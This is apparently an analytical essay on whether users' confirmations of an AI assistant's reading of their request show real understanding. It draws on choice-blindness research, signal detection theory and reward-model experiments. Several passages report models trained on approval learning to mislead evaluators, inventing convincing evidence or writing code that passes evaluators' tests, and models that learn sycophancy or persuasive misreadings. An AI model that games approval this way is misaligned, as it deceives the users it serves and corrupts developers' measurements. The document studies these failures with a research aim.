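A personal stake may do less than it seems to help people notice a swapped choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* supports this, although children's choices in an experiment differ greatly from an adult's own request. The sample of 50 is also small. That doesn't undermine the main result, since the plausible range for unnoticed swaps is 86 to 94 percent, but it makes it hard to compare kinds of people. Language models first sorted the explanations, and Wu then checked the sorting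 by hand.

The 91 percent also doesn't mean that 91 percent of preference labels are wrong, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps anything and the platform records the choice when the annotator makes it. Wu deliberately flipped labels in a separate experiment to see how wrong ones affect a reward model. The human experiment shows that people often fail to defend a choice they have just made, which matters more for an intent check, where failing to object counts as agreement.

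### People who notice and say nothing

Participants can notice a swap without objecting to it. In Wu's experiment, 40 percent of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the usual explanation for choice blindness. They had 64 people choose between photographs or faces, swapped 8 of 30 choices, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not people reported them. Participants also failed to report swaps they had noticed. The results depended strongly on how different the two pictures were, contrary to what Johansson and colleagues had found with faces.

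Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps without reporting them. It's a serious challenge to the claim that people are blind to their own choices, but a wider pupil shows only that something registered, and the person may not have been able to say what. Some comparisons also rest on as few as 11 people. Participants had five seconds to look at each picture before they spoke, and there were more swaps to notice than in most earlier experiments, so it may have been easier to notice a swap without reporting it here than in the original card trick.

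People can keep quiet for ordinary reasons. The questionnaire listed several, including thinking they had pressed the wrong key, suspecting a computer fault, hesitating to say anything and not caring. The manager might likewise think "I must have worded that badly" and let the assistant carry on.

Wu thinks the difference doesn't matter for training data, since a person who notices and says nothing produces the same label as one who doesn't notice. Wu is right about the label, but if the manager noticed, she had an intent and the model's sentence didn't displace it. A button that makes objecting easier might be all she needs. It wouldn't help someone who has lost track of what she wanted.

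People sometimes make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when an incorrect action had led to them. So even a rater's firm rejection doesn't prove that the model's interpretation was wrong.

### Can a confirmation create the intent?

One response is that the manager's history doesn't matter. It's her shop and her mailing, and if she says she wants the 500 highest spenders, nobody is in a position to tell her that she doesn't. Seth Herd's "do what I mean and check" leans this way, since under it the person decides what they intend and the system only has to understand what they meant. Herd sees an advantage in not having to work out anyone's "true" intent, which is very hard to know.

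This argument is convincing when the user hadn't already decided the point. Suppose a customer asks a waiter for "something light", the waiter suggests the sole, and she says yes. She has ordered the sole, and the fact that she didn't have fish in mind beforehand is no reason to object. People use assistants partly because they don't want to settle every detail in advance.

But the restaurant can't cite her answer as evidence that its waiters guess orders well, because she might have said yes to the salad just as readily. The other side's main argument is that an intent can't be used to check whether the model understood the message if the model's own sentence produced that intent. Suppose one assistant proposes the top spenders, another proposes people who bought something last spring, and the manager would accept whichever she saw. Her "yes" is then no evidence of which assistant read her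 message better.

Herd holds that a system must not change people's intent on purpose, and he thinks a system that understood what manipulation is could avoid it. That wouldn't prevent anchoring, because an honest wrong guess can displace the manager's intent as easily as a deliberately misleading one. His position also contains two standards that can give different results. What she meant by her message is a fact about the past, and she can't change it by deciding something new.

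Doctors face a similar problem with informed consent, where a doctor explains the options and the patient chooses. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean that if patients form their preferences during the explanation, the doctor is helping to create the preference that is supposed to authorise the treatment. Without concluding that consent is worthless, MacLean thought doctors should recognise what they are doing, avoid dominating the patient, and have a longer exchange than usual.

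Slovic is fairly optimistic about such help. He quotes the advice that people who survey the public about the value of wetlands or clean air should work "as architects", helping people build a defensible answer, rather than as archaeologists digging for one that was already there. An assistant could help the manager plan her mailing in the same way, and she might end up with a better plan than she could have made alone. But her satisfaction with that plan wouldn't show that the assistant had understood her original request.

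Much of the disagreement comes from treating the manager's "yes" as both permission to act and evidence that the model understood her. The permission is sound if she had left the point open or has come to prefer the model's idea. It's much weaker if the model's sentence displaced her intent, because she would withdraw her permission as soon as somebody mentioned the complaints. The "yes" is evidence of understanding only to the extent that she compared the sentence with an intent she already had. Training a model to understand requests depends on that evidence, and permission doesn't supply it.

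### Telling endorsement from anchoring

The most promising way to separate these cases is to change the conditions under which the manager answers. A researcher could ask her again after a delay, show her another reading first, or put the alternatives next to the model's reading. Asking her why she said yes won't separate them, since people explain a choice that was swapped for theirs as fluently as one they made. The table gives the results we might expect if she accepted "keep the 500 highest spenders".

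| Test | Her intent was displaced | She had left the point open | She prefers the model's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again later, without showing the reading | She may go back to removing people who unsubscribed | Her answer may drift | She still wants the top spenders |
| Show a different reading first | Her answer may change | Her answer may change | Her answer stays the same |
| Show "remove people who unsubscribed" alongside | She probably recognises it and switches | She could go either way | She keeps the top spenders |

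Some evidence suggests that a delay would work. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they made a decision, but that the shifts had disappeared a week later, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment. They suggest that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and aren't bound by them later. If this applied to intent checks, an assistant could ask the manager again after a short break, before sending anything. The question would have to be open, such as "Which customers should get the mailing?", because showing her the same sentence would influence her again.

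But an influence can last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had 140 people answer a political survey on a tablet, and the tablet then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read out the position shown, and the other half also explained it. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. A week later, attitudes had shifted in both groups, and considerably more among those who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results.

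So the manager could still want the top spenders a week later because the model's sentence had permanently changed what she wanted. She may not be able to tell from memory, since Johansson, Hall and Sikström (2008), in *From Change Blindness to Choice Blindness*, found that people often remembered the swapped choice as their own. How long such a change lasts probably depends on the subject and on what people do in the meantime. According to Strandberg and colleagues, an earlier experiment with faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a shift in preferences that had disappeared after a week. An interface that makes people justify their confirmations, perhaps to slow them down, might make the effect of a mistaken confirmation last longer.

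A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the manager may have thought more about the mailing overnight. To allow for this, the researcher would need a second group who answered the open question twice without ever seeing a reading. Only the extra changes in the first group would suggest that the original confirmations hadn't been solid.

Testing the effect of order requires many people with similar requests. Half would see the spending cutoff first, half would see the unsubscribed customers first, and everyone would choose one of the two readings. If 70 percent choose the spending cutoff when it comes first and 40 percent when it comes second, the order must have decided the answer for at least 30 percent of them. The test can't identify those people, because each person sees only one order. It also can't show whether the first reading replaced an intent they already had or gave them one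 when they had none.

Showing the alternatives together is the easiest test to build into a product. It is also the most likely to help someone whose intent was displaced, because she may recognise it, but it works only if her intent is among the alternatives. The policy experts who edited GPT-4's topics ended up with a much shorter list than those who started from scratch, and a manager choosing between three readings by the same model may not think of a fourth.

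Choosing from a list can also change what people want. Slovic describes a choice between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67 percent picked the one that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4 percent of their answers implied the same preference. Slovic argues that choosing favours the option that is better on the most important feature, which is also the easiest choice to justify. A manager who picks from a list of interpretations may therefore pick the one that sounds most businesslike, even though she would have written something else herself.

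If she passes all three tests, we have good reason to act on her answer. Passing is weaker evidence that the model understood her message, because someone who had left the point open could come to like the model's idea and pass too. To know whether she had wanted the top spenders from the start, we would need a record from before she read the sentence.

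## What a confirmation rate measures and what training on it rewards

A developer with such records could sort the model's interpretations into those that matched what people had wanted and those that didn't, then count how many in each group people accepted. Without the records, the developer sees only the total number of acceptances, which can go up even when fewer interpretations match what people wanted.

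### Why the model with more confirmations can be worse

Call the share of interpretations that match the prior intent q, the match rate. People turn down some matching interpretations, perhaps because the wording confused them, and that share is r, the false rejection rate. They also accept some interpretations that don't match, and that share is a, the false acceptance rate. Every confirmation comes from one of these two groups, so the confirmation rate C is:

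C = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a

The share of confirmed interpretations that are right is the first part divided by the total:

q(1 − r) / C

Two hypothetical models each interpret 1,000 requests. People reject 5 percent of the correct interpretations from each model, so r = .05.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate (q) | .80 | .70 |
| False acceptance rate (a) | .20 | .60 |
| Correct interpretations that people confirm | 760 | 665 |
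| Misreadings that people confirm | 40 | 180 |
| Confirmation rate (C) | 80% | 84.5% |
| Confirmed interpretations that are right | 95% | 79% |

A developer who chooses by confirmation rate will pick Model B, even though it misreads 300 people and Model A misreads 200. People confirm more than four times as many of Model B's misreadings, perhaps because they sound more sensible than Model A's or because Model B gives reasons for them.

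Collecting more confirmations doesn't solve this. A million of them would give a very precise value for C, but C is a single number that depends on three unknowns. If r is .05 and people confirm 80 percent of interpretations, the model could have interpreted 80 percent of requests correctly while people accepted 20 percent of its wrong interpretations. It could also have interpreted half the requests correctly while people accepted 65 percent of the wrong interpretations, or none correctly while people accepted 80 percent.

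The confirmation rate, C, sets an upper limit on the match rate, q. If people reject only 5 percent of correct interpretations, q can't be higher than C/.95, so a model with a confirmation rate of 50 percent can't have understood more than about 53 percent of requests. Provided people rarely reject correct interpretations, a low confirmation rate therefore means the model often misunderstands requests, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean it usually understands them.

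How strongly a single "yes" supports an interpretation depends on the ratio (1 − r)/a. Before anyone answers, the odds that one of Model A's interpretations is right are 4 to 1. A "yes" multiplies those odds by .95/.20, or 4.75, raising them to 19 to 1. For Model B, a "yes" multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, from 2.3 to 1 up to 3.7 to 1.

If a = 1 − r, people accept wrong interpretations as often as correct ones. The ratio is then 1, and a confirmation gives no information about what the person wanted. For example, if people accept 95 percent of both kinds, the confirmation rate is 95 percent for every model, however often its interpretations are correct. If a is higher than 1 − r, a "yes" is evidence against the interpretation. This could happen if a model phrased its correct interpretations clumsily and its wrong ones well.

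### Working back to the match rate

If the developer knows a and r, they can rearrange the formula to find q:

q = (C − a) / (1 − r − a)

This gives .60/.75 = .80 for Model A and .245/.35 = .70 for Model B, so the developer would now choose correctly. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from a test that misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people.

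The values of a and r have to come from separate measurements for each model, such as tests with deliberately planted misreadings. A developer who measured a on Model A and used that value for Model B would get (.845 − .20)/.75 = .86, which would make the worse model look even better than its confirmation rate did.

The correction also becomes less reliable as a rises, because the denominator shrinks. If the developer's estimate of a is off by .05 in either direction, Model A's match rate comes out between .79 and .81, while Model B's comes out between .65 and .74. When a = 1 − r, the denominator is zero and the correction is undefined.

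All of this assumes that every user had a prior intent. Suppose a fifth of Model A's users hadn't decided the point, and 90 percent of them accepted whatever the model proposed. The overall confirmation rate would be 82 percent, and the corrected match rate would be .83 instead of .80. The error is small here, but it grows with the share of undecided users, because the correction counts some of their agreement as understanding.

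### Telling answers apart, or just accepting more

False acceptances can rise because people have become worse at noticing misreadings, or because they notice them as well as before but need less convincing to say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, has a separate measure for each cause.

The theory assumes that each interpretation gives the person some feeling of how well it fits. Correct interpretations usually feel better than wrong ones, but not always, so the two sets of feelings form overlapping bell curves. The person says yes whenever the feeling is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

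d′ = z(share of correct ones accepted) − z(share of wrong ones accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of correct ones accepted) + z(share of wrong ones accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the person can't tell right interpretations from wrong ones. A negative criterion means they lean toward saying yes.

These formulas help interpret the experiment in which Zheng and colleagues had an assistant ask some people two questions before answering. The sensitivity and criterion below are calculated from the group averages they reported.

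| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.00 | −0.38 |

People mainly became more willing to accept answers, while their sensitivity hardly changed and, if anything, rose. If only the criterion had moved, with sensitivity still at 0.56, people would have accepted about 74 percent of correct answers and 54 percent of faulty ones, very close to the actual rates. If only sensitivity had changed, they would have accepted slightly fewer faulty answers than before.

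People's confidence followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence in using a correct answer unchanged rose from 69.8 without questions to 78.1 with them. For faulty answers it rose from 56.8 to 63.1, though that rise wasn't statistically significant. The gap in confidence between correct and faulty answers stayed about the same.

The experiment also shows a confirmation rate rising while the share of correct answers stayed fixed at one in three. People accepted 46 percent of answers without questions and 60 percent with them, so a company watching only the acceptance rate would have seen an improvement of 14 percentage points. But about 44 percent of the accepted answers were correct without questions, and about 42 percent with them.

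This calculation is limited because each person judged only one correct answer and two faulty ones. That is too few to estimate individual sensitivity, and averaging over people with different thresholds tends to make sensitivity look lower than it is. A rough estimate that treats every answer as independent gives a standard error of about 0.24 for the change in sensitivity and 0.12 for the change in criterion. The small rise in sensitivity could easily be chance, but the shift toward acceptance probably isn't. Part of that shift may also reflect answers that suited people's tastes better after the questions.

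The distinction between threshold and sensitivity matters when choosing a remedy. A warning such as "this may be wrong" mostly encourages people to raise their threshold for accepting an answer. When sensitivity is low, a higher threshold also makes them reject many correct answers. With a sensitivity of 0.56, people could get their false acceptance rate down to 10 percent only by rejecting about three quarters of the correct answers, which few users would tolerate. Catching more misreadings without so many false rejections would require raising sensitivity, for example by reminding users why they wrote the request.

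Vague suspicion also rarely led people to act in this experiment. When participants said afterwards that they had suspected a problem but hadn't identified it, they had left the faulty paragraph alone 90 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when they had noticed nothing. So some of the evidence people pick up never reaches the developer, because a button with two options records only whether the evidence was strong enough to make them act.

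### What a model learns from a "yes"

Suppose the developer trains the model on confirmations, with a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". An interpretation's average reward is then its confirmation rate. The model can raise this rate by interpreting more requests correctly or by getting more of its misreadings accepted.

In the formula, raising the match rate by one percentage point adds 1 − r − a points to the confirmation rate, and raising the false acceptance rate by one point adds 1 − q. For Model A, those gains are .75 and .20, so a one-point increase in the match rate raises the confirmation rate nearly four times as much. For Model B, they are .35 and .30, so making misreadings more acceptable raises the confirmation rate almost as much as guessing better.

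Training can still favor the right interpretation when people accept some misreadings. If they accepted every kind of misreading equally often, the interpretation that was right most often would still earn the most confirmations (as long as a was below 1 − r), but the differences would be smaller and the model would learn more slowly. Training can favor the wrong interpretation when people accept some kinds of misreading more readily than others.

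Imagine that many shop managers write "Cut the customer list down for the spring mailing." Sixty percent of them mean "remove people who unsubscribed" and 40 percent mean "keep the 500 highest spenders". Managers who wanted the top spenders notice the mistake fairly easily, and accept the unsubscribing interpretation only 20 percent of the time. But the spending cutoff sounds businesslike, so managers who wanted something else accept it 70 percent of the time. With r = .05 again, the confirmation rates are:

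remove people who unsubscribed: .60 × .95 + .40 × .20 = .65

keep the 500 highest spenders: .40 × .95 + .60 × .70 = .80

The spending cutoff earns more reward even though it is wrong more often. This can happen without the model trying to persuade anyone, because training makes whatever earned more confirmations more likely.

The size of this effect depends on how hard the developer optimises. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard version of RLHF that maximises reward while limiting how far the model moves from its original behaviour. If the optimisation works perfectly, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × reward), where β measures the optimisation pressure, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

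If the model originally offered the unsubscribing interpretation 60 percent of the time and the spending cutoff 40 percent, a β of 5 would raise the spending cutoff's share to about 59 percent, and a β of 10 to 75 percent. With a β of 10, the confirmation rate would rise from 71 to 76 percent, while the share of managers the model understood would fall from 52 to 45 percent.

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's belief even when the belief is wrong. In an intent check, the user affirms the model's guess instead, but the first part of the paper's analysis still applies because it covers any definable behaviour. They prove that optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(β × reward) among the original model's responses, where a larger β means stronger optimisation. Under weak optimisation, the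 behaviour becomes more common if responses that show it receive a higher average reward than responses that don't. Under strong optimisation, a few responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average.

The size of the shift also depends on how much the model's interpretations varied before training. If the model already gives the same interpretation nearly every time, optimisation has few alternatives to reinforce. Confirmations can change its behaviour most on vague requests, which it could plausibly interpret in several ways. These are also the requests for which developers most want an intent check.

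Optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but doesn't create one, so the bias has to come from people's answers. There is some evidence of this for sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. Shapira and colleagues' computational experiments found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

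They also propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. A developer can apply this penalty because the conversation shows whether a response endorses the user's belief. A similar penalty on acceptable misreadings would be much harder to apply, because "keep the 500 highest spenders" reads the same whether or not the manager meant it.

### Has training on approval made models more convincing?

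The best-known experiment on this is some years old and used models that are small by current standards. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answer, and another to write programs. The rewards approximated human approval. For the stories, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and a second on general preferences between chatbot answers. Programs earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

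People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. They could earn more by judging correctly.

| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
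| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness, *q*, barely improved, while *C* increased and *a* increased by 18 to 24 points. The story model had learned to give more consistent arguments for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

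That would be strong evidence, but the story experiments had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the stories so short that they no longer had enough information to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions, so the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model couldn't recognise a right answer either, because it wasn't given the story at all. In Chandna and colleagues' reproduction, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98 percent of the time. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

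They then reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving the full story to both the trained model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions, so the programming result still stands, but with some doubt.

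Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably inflated, and that the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary training on annotators' judgments. It would be hard to predict from its figures what training on confirmations would do. But the flaws in this reading comprehension experiment resemble the normal conditions of an intent check. The manager's message leaves out the customers' complaints, so the assistant often can't work out what she meant, just as the story model couldn't find the answer. A reward model trained on confirmations has no access to her prior intent either.

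Chandna and colleagues also distinguish annotators' feedback from users' feedback. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in real products trained on what users liked. A manager who confirms a model's interpretation of her own request is giving user feedback.

### How many wrong labels does it take?

Wu, who ran the experiment with swapped choices between AI responses, also tested how much wrong labels damage a reward model. This bears on whether mistaken confirmations average out in a large dataset. He took about 160,000 pairs of responses labeled by which one people preferred, swapped the labels on a random share of them, and trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the result.

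Wu measured how much higher, on average, the reward model scored the preferred response than the rejected one. Halving this margin required swaps on 16.3 percent of the pairs for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for the larger one. These swaps came on top of errors already in the dataset, which Wu puts at 10 to 15 percent.

Accuracy, the usual measure, showed little of the damage from swapped labels. It is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher, by any amount. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent. Yet on about 11 percent of test pairs, the model trained with 10 percent swapped preferred the opposite response from a model trained on the original labels.

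Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with an undamaged reward model. With half the labels swapped, the chosen responses were no better than random picks. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so to a developer looking at those scores, the responses would have seemed to improve steadily.

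Random swaps are fairly mild errors because they weaken a preference without reversing it. If 80 percent of people prefer one response and 30 percent of the labels are swapped at random, 62 percent of the labels still favour that response. But mistaken confirmations all favour the model's interpretation, and they can reverse the preference, as they did with the spending cutoff.

The effect of errors also depends on which pairs they affect. When Wu swapped the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40 percent of test pairs. Swapping the 30 percent with the largest margins reversed only 23 percent. Mistaken confirmations may well be more common on close calls, since people in Hall and colleagues' survey corrected altered opinions more often when they felt strongly.

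Checking the reward model on new data might not reveal the problem. Wu left the test labels unchanged, so the damage could show up at least slightly, but a developer who trains on confirmations will probably test on confirmations too. If managers readily accept the spending cutoff in both sets, a reward model that favours it will predict the test answers very well, much as GPT-4 scored better against labels it had suggested. Wu mentions statistical tests that can detect when as few as 10 percent of labels have been swapped, but they require several trained models or a reference model known to be clean.

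These reward models are much smaller than the ones companies use, and Wu didn't run a full round of reinforcement learning. The larger model tolerated about twice as many swaps, so still larger ones might do better. A larger model may be better at finding the pattern beneath random errors, but size wouldn't obviously help with a consistent lean, which a larger model could learn more accurately.

Replacing the human raters with language models wouldn't restore the missing information, since a language model has no prior intent to consult. It could also be easy to sway. Wu had 15 models choose between responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected, apparently by looking back at the reasons they had written. Without those reasons in the conversation, one model's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. When Wu described the choice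 correctly but said the other response was much better, the median model gave in 91.4 percent of the time.

### Interpreting a "yes" through what the person believed

Another approach is to accept that people's feedback contains mistakes and work out what people were responding to when they gave it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an earlier experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because it looked like a grasp. Ordinary training would reward putting the hand in front of the ball. A developer who knew that people believed they were seeing a grasp could reward grasping instead.

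Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a list of features, each present to some degree. A person likes or dislikes each feature by a certain amount. The true value of the behaviour and the person's feedback on it are then:

true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × how much the person likes it)

feedback = sum of (strength the person believes each feature has × how much the person likes it)

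The developer knows the feedback and wants the true value. If they also know what the person believed about each example, they can solve for how much the person likes each feature, then use those preferences to calculate the true value of what actually happened.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates pieces of code. One piece is valid but contains a security hole that she doesn't notice. If she doesn't notice a security hole in any of the other pieces either, her ratings contain no information about how she feels about security holes, and the developer could end up with a reward that favours them. Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" to mean the range of rewards that fit the feedback equally well.

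Suppose she rates the code with the unnoticed security hole +1, and rates a similar piece with a hole she does notice −2. An ordinary learning system would treat these ratings as contradictory. But if the developer knows she thought the first piece was safe, the difference shows that she values a security hole at −3, and her mistake does no harm.

The correction for the match rate works in a similar way. The numbers a and r describe how often people are mistaken about whether an interpretation fits, and a developer who knows them can recover q. For the mailing request, the correction gives (.65 − .20)/(.95 − .20) = .60 for removing people who unsubscribed and (.80 − .70)/(.95 − .70) = .40 for keeping the top spenders. Using these corrected values as rewards would train the model toward the interpretation that is right more often. A similar ambiguity arises when a = 1 − r, because every match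 rate then produces the same feedback, and even knowing exactly how people make mistakes doesn't help the developer recover q.

For real requests, this would require a false acceptance rate for each kind of interpretation or, ideally, a model of what each person believed when she said yes. For the manager, that model would cover whether she thought the top 500 would leave out the people who had complained, and whether she read the sentence at all. Lang and Forré show that the developer's model of her beliefs doesn't have to be exact, but it must be able to represent her real values and feedback, and the examples she rates must contain enough information to remove the ambiguity.

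Anchoring can also violate one of their assumptions. Their theory allows a person to be wrong about what the system did, but it assumes that how much she likes each feature stays the same from one example to the next. If the model's sentence makes the manager misremember what she meant, the theory can treat that as a false belief. But if the sentence changes what she wants, the developer no longer has one fixed set of values to recover.

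Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and they suggest adapting a large AI model to obtain a belief model in practice. That seems reasonable for a robot hand, since an AI model could learn how a video looks to a person. For an intent check, it is close to circular. To judge whether the manager was mistaken when she confirmed "keep the 500 highest spenders", the AI model would have to estimate what she originally meant, which is the same guess she was asked to check.

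## Ways to record intent independently of the model's reading

A developer can ask the shop manager what she means before she sees the model's interpretation, instead of guessing later. Warning her about anchoring is a poor substitute. In Akter and colleagues' study, a warning reduced the 19-percentage-point effect of suggestions by only about 2 points.

### Asking before the interpretation appears

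When the manager sends "Cut the customer list down for the spring mailing", the assistant could first ask, "Which customers should get the mailing, and why?" She might type "everyone except the people who asked us to stop". The model interprets her original message without seeing this answer, so the developer can compare the model's interpretation with her answer regardless of what she later confirms. An outside rater can also write down his own reading without seeing the model's, but this records only his guess at what she meant.

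Her note is a better request than her original message, so the model should eventually see it. The model can first interpret the original message alone, for the measurement, and then use the note to do the work. Writing the note takes time, and few people would tolerate an extra question with every request, but a developer needs only a sample of requests to estimate how often the model understands people.

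*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotation project at Duolingo, a language-learning company. Annotators labelled short sentences in 11 languages by what each one revealed about the speaker, such as whether the speaker was an adult or a vegetarian. They saw a model's answers only after making their own initial judgments. A senior expert later reviewed some of the disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

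The project shows that this order is practical in routine work, but not how much anchoring it prevents, because the researchers had no comparison group that saw the model's answers first. The model could also have influenced annotators through their instructions, since experts had asked GPT-4o to find patterns in sample sentences and drew on its suggestions when they rewrote the labelling rules. An intent check would have the same weakness if the model wrote the questions on the manager's form. For example, it might ask "How many customers should stay on the list?" when she doesn't have a number in mind.

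Deciding first may also make people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think, in which they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

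When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people who used the three other designs. Those designs also reduced how often people followed the AI's mistakes, from 64 to 48 percent. People who had no AI still did much better on the same questions, picking the right ingredient 49 percent of the time.

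The three designs gave similar results, so the benefit may have come from making people think rather than from deciding first. People found the designs more complex, and tended to do worst on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked most. A product team that goes by user ratings might therefore drop a step that helps users catch those mistakes. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

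### When the first answer is incomplete

One objection to recording intent early is that people leave things out. In the Duolingo project, the annotators who produced the original labels worked alone. They rarely applied a label wrongly, but for most labels they missed many of the sentences that should have had it, often about half. The researchers had deliberately picked sentences on which the model and the annotators disagreed, which exaggerates the omissions. Still, the manager's note could be accurate and omit much of what she wants.

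An incomplete note is still useful if people mostly add to their first statements without contradicting them. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) reports that only 4 of 75 conversations between people and an assistant contained a request incompatible with what the person had said earlier. A language model first flagged possible reversals and people checked only those, so the count may be too low. The conversations also can't show how many additions came from the person and how many from the assistant's drafts.

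The developer also has to decide what an omission from the record means. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) describes simulated users whose recorded preferences cover only the points they care about, so any reasonable assumption is acceptable on the rest. This is a good model for the manager's record, which could note that she wants the people who unsubscribed removed and doesn't mind how many names remain. But the researchers wrote their simulated users' preferences, so they could decide that an omission meant indifference. A real manager might not mention that she wants to keep her best customers because she takes it for granted.

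A button marked "I hadn't decided" would help to separate these cases, as long as the manager sees it before the model's interpretation. If she reads "keep the 500 highest spenders" first, she may no longer think of herself as undecided. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. When they had money at stake, people with advice still declined only 7 percent of the time.

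Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to change it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of abnormality in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw an AI's results alongside each X-ray, and the other eight saw the results only after giving provisional answers. Those eight changed just 70 of their 10,560 answers.

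They also agreed with the AI less often than the other group did when it reported an abnormality (65 percent of cases, against 71). On the findings with the clearest correct answers, they were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 percent, against 62) but less accurate when it was right (94 percent, against 96). These are small differences in a small study. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so answering first took no extra time.

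The AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall, so they probably kept some answers they should have changed. The manager has less reason to defer to the model, because it doesn't know what she meant better than she does. But she might prefer the top spenders once she has read the idea, and feel awkward saying so after writing something else. The assistant could ask her what she meant by her message, to measure how well the model understood it, and separately ask what she wants now, to get her permission to act.

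Other experts have changed their answers much more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compares pathologists' assessments with and without an AI's advice, using a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

A pathologist who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and ends at 50 has moved half the distance to the advice, which is a weight of .5. The average weight was .51, and pathologists moved further under time pressure. They moved toward the AI's answer whether it made their own answers better or worse. If a developer let people overwrite their first answers, about half of the original difference from the AI would disappear from the record. The manager's note therefore needs its own field that she can't edit after the model's interpretation appears.

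### Offering several interpretations

The assistant could also show the manager two or three interpretations and let her choose. This gives her a chance to recognise what she meant without having a single proposal as her only starting point. She should have a box for writing something else, in case none is right.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a prompt for getting such lists from a model. The prompt asks for up to five interpretations of an ambiguous question, with an answer to each, and a single answer if the question is clear. With the prompt alone, the three models in one comparison covered every interpretation of an ambiguous question only about 36 to 40 percent of the time, so a list can look thorough and still omit what the manager wanted. Training the models to reason about intent improved their results.

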